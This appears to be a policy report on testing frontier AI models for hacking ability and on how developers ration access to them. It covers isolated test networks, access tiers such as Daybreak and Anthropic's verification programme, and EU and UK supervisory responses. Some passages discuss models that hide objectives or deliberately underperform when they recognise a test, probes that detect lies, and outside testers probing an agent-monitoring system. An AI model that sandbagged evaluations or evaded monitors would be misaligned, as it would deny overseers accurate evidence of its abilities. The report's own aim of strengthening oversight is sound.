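The test machines need their own network, with no route to the internet or to the agency's other systems. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the connection to it should carry only traffic to and from the model. The machines should hold no real passwords or personal data. Someone with the authority to stop a run should watch it live, and the logs should go where the model can't reach them. Before the first run, a specialist from outside the team should try to find a way out of the test network, and the agency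 should know whom to call if something goes wrong.

Isolation can make the model look weaker, since a real attacker could download tools or read documentation online. The agency can compensate by putting copies of common tools and manuals inside the test network. It should not open the internet connection for the sake of realism.

A successful test produces a list of unrepaired flaws, perhaps with working exploits. The agency has to store this list safely and report the flaws to the software makers quickly. An agency that can't yet do both should run its tests at an experienced institute or at the AI developer's offices.

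### Checking the findings and reporting the limits

Reviewers should first remove duplicates and then reproduce each finding on a clean copy of the program. They shouldn't know which model wrote each report, because they may be more generous to a famous one. For logic flaws, reviewers have to decide whether the behaviour breaks a rule the program was meant to enforce, and they can reasonably disagree.

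If there are too many reports to check, the agency should draw a random sample instead of choosing the most severe ones, as Anthropic did. If six reports in a random sample of 60 are false alarms, the overall false-alarm rate is probably between 5 and 20 per cent. That may be precise enough to plan staffing, though not to compare two similar models.

The published conclusion should cover only what was tested. An agency could report that a named version of the model, with its filters and trained refusals off and up to 100 million tokens per run, failed in all 59 runs to take over a particular simulated network, and that its true success rate could still be just under 5 per cent. It should not report that the model can't take over networks. If the developer allowed only a week, or refused to supply the helpful-only version, the report should say so next to the result.

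### Trading access against data and computing power

An agency that can't get deep access may be able to ask for more queries or computing power instead. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (November 2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far access, queries and computing power can replace one another. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to audit other models, and varied how much of the audited model each probe could access, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

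They tried this on three tasks:

- **Fairness.** The probe estimated how differently a simple model treats two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for the larger probes, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.
- **Manipulation.** The probe had to notice when a developer passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. With only the model's final prediction, the probe did no better than guessing, however many queries it had. Access to the model's raw score and internal layers helped most.
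- **Lying.** The probe judged whether replies from four open-weight language models were lies. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, 3,000 examples without internal access gave an average score of 0.90. Only 100 examples with access to one internal layer gave 0.92, and 3,000 examples with that layer gave 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing.

None of the three tasks involved finding software vulnerabilities, and Goyal and colleagues used small artificial models for the first two. They caution that their results don't represent every kind of audit.

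Still, a software flaw that the model reports shows up in its outputs, as the fairness gap does. If an agency testing for vulnerabilities has to choose between seeing the model's activations and making ten times as many runs, it should probably take the runs. The choice could be different if it suspects the developer of substituting another model, because detecting that is closer to the manipulation task. Someone could check this guess by applying the same method to an open-weight model and a set of planted flaws.

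### Claims that behaviour can't settle

All the tests so far judge a model by its behaviour. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that laws increasingly require evidence these tests can't provide, such as proof that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides something during a test leaves the same record as a model with nothing to hide, so more tests of the same kind don't distinguish the two.

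Behavioural tests can establish that a model finds vulnerabilities, and Seth and Sankarapu rate behavioural evidence as sufficient for showing that a capability is present. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is harder. The calculation for 59 failures assumes that the model was trying. If it recognised the test and held back, the failures put no upper limit on its true success rate.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. They cite a study in which probes that read a model's activations caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 1 per cent of honest ones. But in experiments by Goyal and colleagues, probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on and only 0.67 on new kinds. A supervisor wouldn't know beforehand what kind of deception to expect, so the second figure is more relevant. Seth and Sankarapu accept that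 these methods aren't yet mature enough to close the gap by themselves.

The argument is logically correct, but it can make behavioural tests seem weaker than they are. To fool a careful agency, a model would have to recognise the test in every run and underperform by a believable amount each time. Fine-tuning the model on examples of successful work would make this harder. An agency that has taken these steps can fairly tell hospitals that it found no sign of the ability, though it can't promise that the ability is absent.

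### Evaluators inside the company

Some questions are about the company more than the model, such as whether its staff would notice an agent leaving a test environment. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside the developer's offices, with much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. Banking and nuclear power already have on-site inspections of this kind.

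The evaluation organisation METR made the first attempt in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The staff member found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive promised a continuing arrangement.

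The main benefit for a supervisor is that evaluators can examine sensitive systems without removing anything. An embedded team could also use the company's logs to check the matters that the AI Office was still asking about in writing in November.

The main danger of embedding evaluators in the company is that they may lose their independence. Evaluators who share an office with the company's staff may come to see problems as the staff do, or may hope to work there. If they are there only by invitation, the company can decline to invite them back. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger number of outside auditors who are more independent but see less.

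The OpenAI investigation shows how much the host can control. Three researchers had six days to investigate seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. This was better than no outside investigation, but readers had to trust OpenAI about anything outside those questions.

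Charnock and colleagues recommend stronger terms, under which the developer would give reasons for denying any request. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep control of their conclusions. The developer could remove only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would state whether a removal affected the findings. Serious concerns that remained unresolved would go to the company's board or, in time, to a government body.

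These terms would help, but legal backing would make them much stronger. A bank can't remove its supervisor's inspectors because it dislikes their last report. Until AI evaluators have similar protection, a supervisor should treat an embedded assessment as useful evidence about internal practices and still run its own tests of what the model can do.

### The AI Office's consortium

The AI Office has hired contractors for much of its technical work on hacking risks. ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* lists the consulting firms Capgemini and Wavestone and France's national metrology and testing laboratory, LNE, as members. Capgemini will model the risks, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and carry out technical assessments on request. The subjects include automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation.

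This closely matches one part of an earlier tender, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which divides the work into six lots, one of them on cyber offence. The Commission asks contractors for new evaluation tools that stay private to it, a standard procedure for risk assessments, and regular briefings on new models and incidents. The tender also provides for uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people do something harmful.

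According to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, the whole tender was worth 9.08 million euros, or about 1.5 million per lot if the Commission divided it equally. That would pay for a small team and a good set of private tests, but not for a European version of AISI.

The AI Office was also adding 38 people to monitor AI companies when its enforcement powers began in August, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The European Commission expects about 40 more openings for contract staff at the office during 2027, if the budget allows (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* reports that the Commission also plans to support a separate EU capacity for evaluating AI models, due in 2027. The office may therefore depend heavily on its contractors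 for most of the first year of enforcement.

Capgemini's other business could create conflicts of interest. In February, it expanded its partnership with Google Cloud (Capgemini, 2026), and Google develops the Gemini models that the AI Office supervises. Three days later, Capgemini's *Sovereign‑ready cloud and AI innovation set to scale for European enterprises* (2026) announced that its products were available on a European cloud run by Amazon, a partner in Project Glasswing. Capgemini had also joined with Mistral and SAP to sell AI products to regulated industries (Capgemini, 2025). These partnerships could give Capgemini a reason to report too favorably on Gemini or on Mistral's models.

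In December, Capgemini (2025) described a four-year contract, shared with Airbus Protect, PwC and NVISO, to provide cybersecurity services to 71 EU institutions and agencies. The contract gives the firm practical knowledge of the systems that need protection, but alarming test results could increase demand for its services.

There is no public sign that any of this has affected its work. The AI For Developing Countries Forum, a non-profit quoted by ITPro, said the scheme's success would depend partly on whether it could resist "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises.

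The Commission could go further by publishing the consortium's ties to each developer and having LNE lead the tests of any model from one of Capgemini's partners. Its own staff could also rerun a random selection of the tests, since the Commission will have the tools.

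## Setting up staged access

An agency can run such tests only if it has access to the model. In 2026 the developers mostly decided who got access, though the US government could overrule them. Whoever decides has to settle who gets the model first, what they may do with it and when others may use it.

### From GPT-2 to defender-first access

OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote text. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading articles, so it published the smallest version in February and three larger ones by November. Each version went to everybody at once, and OpenAI couldn't withdraw it once people had downloaded the weights.

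*Structured Access* (Toby Shevlane, 2022) proposes a different method, in which the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets people use it under conditions. The developer can then give users different permissions and withdraw them later. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applies this idea to hacking. It argues for giving defenders better access than other users, so that they can strengthen their systems before attackers have similar tools.

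### The programmes of 2026

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. In April, it expected them to search code for flaws, examine compiled programs and carry out penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Attackers use many of the same techniques, so requiring members to work defensively limited their purpose more than their methods. The credits covered the trial period. After that, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

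OpenAI let defenders apply for access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (7 May 2026) describes three levels. Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards. Defenders whom OpenAI had vetted for its Trusted Access for Cyber programme got the same model with fewer refusals. A smaller group that protected critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse less rather than to hack better.

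OpenAI illustrated the levels with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. The default model refused to write an exploit for it. The Trusted Access version wrote one but would not run it against a live web address. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack that address and tested it on a local copy. The published example doesn't show how the model would have identified the address's owner, so the safety of the top level depended heavily on how well the company had vetted its users.

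In August OpenAI reorganised its access levels under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), users approved for Daybreak Blue get general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the outer filters, and users approved for Daybreak Red get models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes Trusted Access for Cyber as the system that controls who may use these capabilities.

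Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners in a paired release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When Fable 5's filters detected a risky request, they passed it to the older Opus 4.8 and notified the user, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. Anthropic said this happened less than 5 per cent of the time. A paired release gives the public most of a new model's benefits immediately, but anyone who gets past the filters also gets some of the restricted abilities.

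On 6 October Anthropic replaced its separate arrangements with three tiers, which its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) calls Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. (A red team attacks its own organisation's systems, or a client's, to test them.) All three include Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered to about 50 organisations six months earlier. Individual researchers could now apply for access with an identity document and a paid account.

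| Choice | Project Glasswing (April) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | Daybreak (August) | Cyber Verification Program (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | Organisations that Anthropic chose | The public for Fable 5, chosen partners for Mythos 5 | Individuals and organisations that apply | Individuals and organisations that apply |
| Permitted use | Defensive work on members' own and open-source code | General use for Fable 5, mainly security work for Mythos 5 | Blue: defence. Red: also exploit validation and vulnerability research | Defence at the lowest tier, authorised attacks on critical systems at the highest |
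| Safeguards | Monitoring without blocking | Fable 5 blocks risky security work, Mythos 5 allows much of it | Blue: outer filters off. Red: also a model that refuses less | Fewer blocks at each higher tier |
| Limit on users | About 50 organisations, then about 200 | None for Fable 5 | None published | None by default for Defense, 75 people for Red Team, 25 for Specialized |

### Who gets in, and on what proof

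Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company chose its new partners for the June expansion because a successful attack on any of their codebases could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to choose companies that will repair software, but a supervisor rarely maintains code that 100 million people rely on, so it would fail the test however much it needed the model. ENISA joined anyway, presumably for another reason, which Anthropic hasn't published. The company did promise priority to "safety testers" in later expansions.

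Anthropic did not name the newcomers, but Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, relaying a *Financial Times* report, lists 14 of their countries. All are friendly to the United States, and they include Australia, France, Germany, India and Japan. Withholding the names is defensible, because thieves could use a list of members to choose targets. But applicants can't prepare if they don't know the criteria, so keeping those secret is harder to justify.

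The October rules are much clearer. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. A company's red team must also document its security programme, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of its skill, such as certificates or published research. A testing firm can instead show one recognised credential. Smaller firms without one can still qualify if they have been registered for a year and have two certified testers and proof of recent work. A government red team, unlike a company's, doesn't have to document a security programme.

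Applicants declare that they have the required security controls, which for the two higher tiers include background checks and devices managed by the organisation. Anthropic does not describe any inspection to confirm this. A developer could reasonably accept a declaration for the lowest tier, but for the highest it should send someone to inspect the controls or accept a recent report from an outside auditor.

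### What users may do, and with which safeguards

Anthropic bans some activities at every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval for internal use covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. Organisations need a second approval to do work for customers.

A supervisor that wants to measure how good the model is doesn't fit either category well, because it isn't securing its own systems and the banks it supervises aren't its customers. A developer could solve this by adding evaluation as a permitted purpose. Supervisors approved for it would get the version with the fewest safeguards and the right to publish their results.

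The access tier an agency receives can matter more than the model. OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as linking several exploits or getting around a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with all safeguards on and 2.0 per cent in Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent. OpenAI recommends Daybreak Blue as the starting point for most defenders, but an agency that received only that tier would see almost nothing of what the company's models can do with such requests.

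However, the more permissive model isn't always the better one. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test of finding flaws and writing them up, which the company attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. A supervisor that wants an upper estimate of capability should ask for both models.

Some users don't need direct access. In August Anthropic argued that the risk is highest when a person can steer the model, and much lower when they receive only a particular output, such as a patch. Its code-scanning product therefore lets customers use Mythos 5 to search their own code, but not give it instructions. This suits a hospital with two IT staff. It is of little use to a supervisor, who would see the flaws the model reported but could not vary the instructions, repeat a failed attempt or test whether the model can build exploits.

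### Records, findings and duration

Anthropic normally requires everyone in its verification programme to let it retain their data so that it can detect misuse, and people review some of the requests that its automatic systems flag. This is awkward for a supervisor, whose requests could reveal which banks or ministries it is worried about. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. A supervisor with this arrangement could agree to hand over particular records if there was a concrete suspicion of misuse.

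The rules on sharing findings are weaker. Glasswing's members were to share lessons with each other as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. Neither company's published terms require members to tell a supervisor what they have found. A government that helps choose the members could make it a condition of membership that they give a supervisor monthly totals of confirmed, fixed and outstanding flaws, without having to describe any flaw still open to attack.

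Access should also run for a stated period and cover the model's successors. Anthropic's October terms promise each tier "new models moving forward", which earlier members of Glasswing could not count on. But the company may narrow or withdraw a user's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. It would be fairer to give a supervisor in the middle of a test written notice and a short period to respond, unless the breach was dangerous.

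### When to open the next stage

Neither company published a measurable condition for widening access. OpenAI expected to admit more people as identity checks and monitoring improved. Anthropic said that a general release had to wait for much stronger safeguards, and on 2 June it wrote that it still had not built them and knew of no other developer that had. It released Fable 5 a week later. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

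A charitable explanation is that Fable 5's filters gave up precision for strength. Anthropic had written that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and the filters also blocked much legitimate security work. But outsiders couldn't tell whether the filters had met a standard or the standard had changed, and the US government ordered restrictions on the model three days after its release.

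A developer could avoid this doubt by publishing a condition in advance, for example:

1. Independent testers have spent four weeks trying to get past the safeguards and have found no general method.
2. Software makers have fixed at least 80 per cent of the serious flaws that users reported more than 90 days ago.
3. If a model that anyone can download comes close to the restricted one on the same tests, the developer reviews the restrictions even if makers have not fixed enough flaws.

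The third rule exists because restrictions protect nobody once attackers have an equivalent model. The exact numbers are debatable. The developer should also say what would make it return to the previous stage.

### An allocation example

In this fictional example, five bodies apply to use a restricted model, and its developer can support two more users. Reach is the number of people who depend on the applicant's own software. Security is how many of ten required controls the applicant has. Duty is 3 if the applicant must judge the model itself, 2 if it must advise or supervise exposed firms, 1 if it must keep an essential service running, and 0 otherwise.

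| Applicant | Reach in millions (rank) | Security out of 10 (rank) | Duty (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn, a file-compression library run by volunteers | 900 (1) | 3 (5) | 0 (joint 4) |
| Corvane, a cloud company | 300 (2) | 10 (1) | 0 (joint 4) |
| Ostmere Water, a utility | 2 (3) | 5 (4) | 1 (3) |
| Norland Cyber Agency | 0.5 (4) | 8 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Norland AI Authority | 0 (5) | 6 (3) | 3 (1) |

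If the developer chooses by reach, Tarn and Corvane get the places. If it chooses by security, Corvane and the Cyber Agency get them, and if it chooses by duty, the AI Authority and the Cyber Agency do. The AI Authority ranks last by reach even though it ranks first by duty. A real regulator would also rank low on a test based on how many people use its code.

The developer could add up each applicant's three ranks, counting a joint fourth place as 4.5. Corvane would win with 7.5, ahead of the Cyber Agency with 8 and the AI Authority with 9. Tarn would come last with 10.5, although a flaw in its library would affect the most people. Adding ranks also lets a strong duty make up for weak security, which is dangerous because the importance of an applicant's work doesn't limit the harm a thief could do with its account.

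A better approach would treat security as a minimum requirement and reserve one place for repair and one for supervision. A minimum of six controls would exclude Tarn and Ostmere Water. Corvane would get the repair place because it has the widest reach of those left, and the AI Authority would get the supervision place. The others would still need help. A security firm with access could scan Tarn's code and pay someone to write the fixes, Ostmere Water could use a product that delivers only patches, and the AI Authority's terms could allow it to share results with the Cyber Agency.

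The minimum number of controls the developer requires affects who gets a place under this rule. If it required seven, the AI Authority would lose its place to the Cyber Agency. A developer that already knew the applicants' scores could choose a minimum that kept out its own regulator, so it should publish the minimum before anyone applies.

### What the public proposals would change

In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in July, the European Commission accepted that safety might justify restrictions but objected that companies often don't explain how they choose who gets access. By the end of 2026 it wants to produce a Blueprint, a guidance document with criteria for different kinds of applicant, from ministries to researchers, and security conditions for all of them. The Blueprint should also encourage companies to tell European bodies early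 about planned programmes, and set out what the EU will do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. The Commission is also considering buying access jointly with member states.

The Blueprint will not oblige companies to do anything. Commissioner Virkkunen told reporters that there would be no new law behind the plan's nine measures, and The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* cites none. Bertuzzi (2026) concluded that Brussels had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate early access. That describes the plan fairly, but the Commission has separate, binding powers under the AI Act.

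The plan's two testing projects have different purposes. The first is a secure platform that ENISA and the JRC are building. Participants will use their own access keys and pay their own costs, so a body without access to a model won't get it there. The Commission says it will use the platform to learn how well models help defenders, not to check whether the models comply with the AI Act. The second project, an evaluation capacity planned for 2027, is meant to examine the risks of the models. Developers could choose it as their outside evaluator, and the AI Office would receive its reports.

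The voluntary framework in President Trump's June order could give American testers early access to a model, but it gives a foreign supervisor no right to use the model or even to see the test results.

The German Marshall Fund wants a coalition of allies to agree on common access standards, safety requirements and export controls. It reports that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for a similar coalition at the G7 summit in France in June, led by the United States and with binding rules that would cover structured access. American leadership would probably make the coalition easier to set up, but it would give the most influence over the rules to the country that can already cut off access.

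| Proposal | What a defender would get | What a regulator would get |
|---|---|---|
| EU Blueprint | Published criteria and a simpler way to apply | Earlier notice of access programmes, but no right to a model |
| EU testing platform | A safe place to try out a model it already has | Combined results on how useful models are for defence |
| EU evaluation capacity | Little directly | Independent reports on a model's risks, if developers take part |
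| US voluntary framework | Little directly | For US agencies, early access if the developer agrees |
| Allied coalition | More predictable access across borders | A place to challenge a cut-off, and shared testing if members agree to it |

### The case for narrow access

Each new user adds an account that someone could steal. If each organisation had a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of an account, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of 50 would lose one in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. For 200 organisations, the size of Glasswing after June, it would be 87 per cent. A thief could use the model or copy a list of unrepaired flaws until someone noticed, but would not get the model's weights.

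This is a good reason to demand strong security, but it doesn't show that only a few organisations should have access. Anthropic requires keys that expire within seven days, and OpenAI required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts from September. Giving access to 200 organisations with such controls may be safer than giving it to 50 without them.

Approved users could also misuse the model. A proof of concept that shows whether a patch works can help someone attack a computer without the patch. The security experts who protested against the June shutdown argued that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", KIRO 7 reports. Their argument is strong for finding flaws, which public models do well, but weaker for building exploits, where Mythos Preview had a clear lead in tests by two groups. A developer can therefore restrict particular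 tasks instead of the whole model.

A harder problem is that an intelligence service might join as a defender, find a flaw in a foreign product and keep it secret for its own hacking. OpenAI says in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) that Daybreak's users include defence and law enforcement organisations. The company says users may only do authorised defensive work, but it would struggle to check what a security service did with a flaw afterwards.

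If a developer excluded all governments, it would shut out supervisors as well. It could instead require public bodies to report every confirmed flaw to the software's maker within a fixed time. Comparing usage records with the reports makers received would expose at least some violations. The rule would also have to apply to the developer's home government, or foreign agencies could fairly see it as a way to disarm only them.

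The most practical reason for a narrow first stage is that repairs take time. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after it announced Glasswing, which is shorter than the 90 days the industry usually waits before publishing a flaw. If a project has 240 flaws and its maintainers can fix five a week, they need 48 weeks to fix them all and would fix only 45 in nine weeks.

A longer head start would help such a project only if attackers had nothing comparable in the meantime. LaCasse reports that Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, also told the European Parliament that companies were already successfully repairing flaws with less sophisticated models. Defenders outside the programme therefore don't have to wait for access to start repairing flaws. According to StateScoop, Anthropic has a programme separate from Glasswing that gives American state and local governments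 credits and training for its public models.

### The case for wider access

Software makers need access before users do, because when the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, every user can install the patch, including a hospital in a country with no access to the model. Small groups of volunteers in many countries write some of the most important parts of the software everyone depends on, so an early-access list made up mainly of large American companies will miss some of these projects. But if a tax office wrote its own programs, nobody else will fix them, so a country with a lot of old custom software benefits much less from other people's repairs.

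Wider access would also let more people check the developer's claims. Harry Law of the University of Cambridge suggested in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) that Anthropic may be cautious because it wants only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks or bureaucracy. He called the AI Office "an unknown quantity" compared with AISI.

Choosing the first tester by its track record is reasonable, but a new agency can't build a record if developers admit only agencies that already have one. A developer could offer the new agency a trial on an older model, using tasks for which AISI has already published results. If the agency got similar results and leaked nothing, it would have earned access to the current model.

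The most political argument is about who decides which organisations get access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power, because access to their models has become a competitive advantage for security firms. Paul Timmers, a former Commission official, warned Schaefer that selective distribution creates a bottleneck that could affect Europe's technological sovereignty. Even OpenAI's George Osborne said that AI companies shouldn't be "the sole arbiters of cyber safety", though he was promoting his company's offer to the EU at the time.

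National priorities also affect who gets help first. In September OpenAI promised a billion dollars of subsidised help over six months for organisations such as water utilities, power companies and small banks. It planned to start in the United States and extend the offer to partner countries later. A European water company therefore has to wait, even though it may run the same pumps and face the same attackers as an American one.

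If the companies released the model to everyone, they would no longer choose who uses it, but not everybody would be equally protected. Large firms have the staff to use a public model well, while a village water company may not even install its software updates. Somebody would still have to decide who gets subsidies and training. The companies could keep the model restricted and still address much of the complaint about their control over access by publishing their criteria, giving written reasons for refusals and allowing appeals to someone outside the company. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might be the best home for large security projects of this kind, but it has not handed the choice of users to one.

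### Signs that an arrangement is failing

A growing backlog of unrepaired flaws is the easiest sign to measure. By 22 May Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Most of the reports were recent, so few fixes could be expected, but some maintainers had already asked the company to slow down. If the number of old, unfixed reports keeps rising, the developer should pay for repairs before it lets more people use the model to search for flaws.

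In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security, which TNW (2026) saw as a response to this bottleneck. The fund gives out credits for using Claude. OpenAI's $1 billion also consists of credits, access and training, according to TNW's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. Credits can help with writing and testing patches, but they don't pay a volunteer to take a month off work to review the patches.

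The age of the version a supervisor can use is just as important. ENISA's access to Mythos 5 became public 93 days after the model's release. A developer should record the delay between a model's release and each public body's access to it, and publish the average. The October rules ought to shorten this delay. Anthropic now lists a newer model, Mythos 5.2, for all tiers. If supervisors don't receive new versions at about the same time as commercial users, they aren't getting the promised access to new models.

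Unexplained refusals are harder to count. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block permitted work. A user might also have the wrong tier, or an administrator might have forgotten to switch the access on. Under Anthropic's rules, a team that exceeds its number of approved users at the two higher tiers can lose the special access in all its workspaces. Testers need to tell these causes apart because only some of them provide evidence about the model, so the developer should attach a reason to every block.

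The last sign is that a government outside the agreement can end it, as the US government did in June. The October rules keep that dependence and make it more formal in one respect, because Anthropic moved Glasswing's existing members to Specialized Access, the tier for which it reviews every application together with the US government. It isn't clear whether foreign members such as ENISA had to pass that review, or whether the US government can object to them later.

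A supervisor should ask about this before it signs, and get the answer in writing. It should also ask the developer to promise to give immediate notice, as far as the law allows, of any government order that affects the supervisor's access, and to let the supervisor keep its logs and results. A supervisor that lost access halfway through a test could then still publish its findings.

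## Supervising firms while the claim is unconfirmed

Negotiating access can take months and a sound test takes weeks more. Banks, hospitals and utilities need to protect their systems in the meantime, and their supervisors can already tell them to. In May 2026, when no euro-area bank had access to Mythos, Frank Elderson of the European Central Bank (ECB) said that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction", according to Free Malaysia Today's *ECB urges banks to brace quickly for AI-assisted cyberattacks* (2026).

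### What a supervisor can require at once

A firm can't repair software it has forgotten it runs, so the supervisor can require it to list every system that outsiders can reach, with the version, supplier and open-source components of each. When a software maker announces a flaw, the firm can then search the list instead of asking every department. To check the list, the supervisor can pick a recently patched product and time how long the firm takes to find every copy.

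**Faster patching.** The supervisor can set shorter patching deadlines for the most exposed systems, but rushed patches can break things. ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement by the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and financial markets, suggests that firms look into automated patching for high-risk systems. It advises them to decide beforehand which patches and systems to include, to test the patches, and to keep a way to reverse them.

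**Capacity to assess reports.** If a bank receives 60 serious reports a week and can assess only 40, it will have a backlog of 260 after 13 weeks. A better tool for finding flaws would make the backlog grow faster. Several firms told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that they saw limited benefit in automated discovery where their processes couldn't keep pace with the output, according to a review the FCA published in September. The supervisor should ask for the age of the oldest unassessed report as well as the total, because the total can stay stable while some reports go unassessed for months.

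**Recovery exercises.** The firm should practise restoring its main services as if an attacker had already broken in and damaged its usual backups. This exercise is useful whether the attacker used Mythos, an older model or a stolen password.

Firms with access to a restricted model will find flaws in software that other firms also use. The supervisor can name a contact, perhaps at the national cybersecurity agency, to receive these findings over a secure channel. A bank that finds a flaw would first report it to the software's maker. It would then tell the contact which product and versions are affected and describe any temporary protection, without including an exploit. The contact could warn other firms without naming the bank.

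Existing reporting duties don't fully cover this. According to Help Net Security, makers of digital products have had to report actively exploited flaws to an EU platform since 11 September. That duty doesn't cover a flaw that a bank finds before any attack. Voluntary sharing is also weak. Important organisations in the EU score only 26.3 out of 100 on ENISA's index for sharing information with their peers.

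AFME's *Frontier AI* (2026), a letter to the ECB from a lobby group for banks, asks supervisors to request mainly aggregate figures, because reports of flaws are among a firm's most sensitive data. The group also wants firms to be able to patch a flaw before they tell anyone, even a regulator. That is reasonable for a program that only one bank uses, but when several banks use the same software, waiting protects the first bank and leaves the others exposed.

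### What financial authorities did in 2026

On 7 April, the day Mythos was announced, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risks and were taking precautions, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on the record, saying in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) that the two officials "went through the cyber risks" with the bankers. These accounts describe a warning, not a formal order. By May, large American banks with access to Mythos were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had flagged, so they could partly check the warning for themselves.

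British authorities changed their tone more than once. In mid-April Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said Anthropic may have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). On 22 April a group of banks and authorities convened by the Bank said the industry was "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told firms in their *joint statement on frontier AI models and cyber resilience* to find, rank and fix flaws faster and "at scale". They added that the statement was not intended to introduce new expectations.

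The joint statement also claimed that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve. This claim went beyond AISI's results, which came from exercises and networks without active defenders. In a more careful letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that success in simulations did not show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets, and that the best models still struggled to work covertly in demanding conditions.

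Bailey nevertheless told firms to plan for more flaws and faster patching over the long term. He reasoned that if models find many more flaws, banks and their suppliers will have to change their systems more often, and some of those changes will cause outages even if no AI attack succeeds. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) likewise warns that patching "could itself become a source of systemic operational risk". By July there was good evidence that Mythos could find real flaws, so this part of the Bank's case was well supported.

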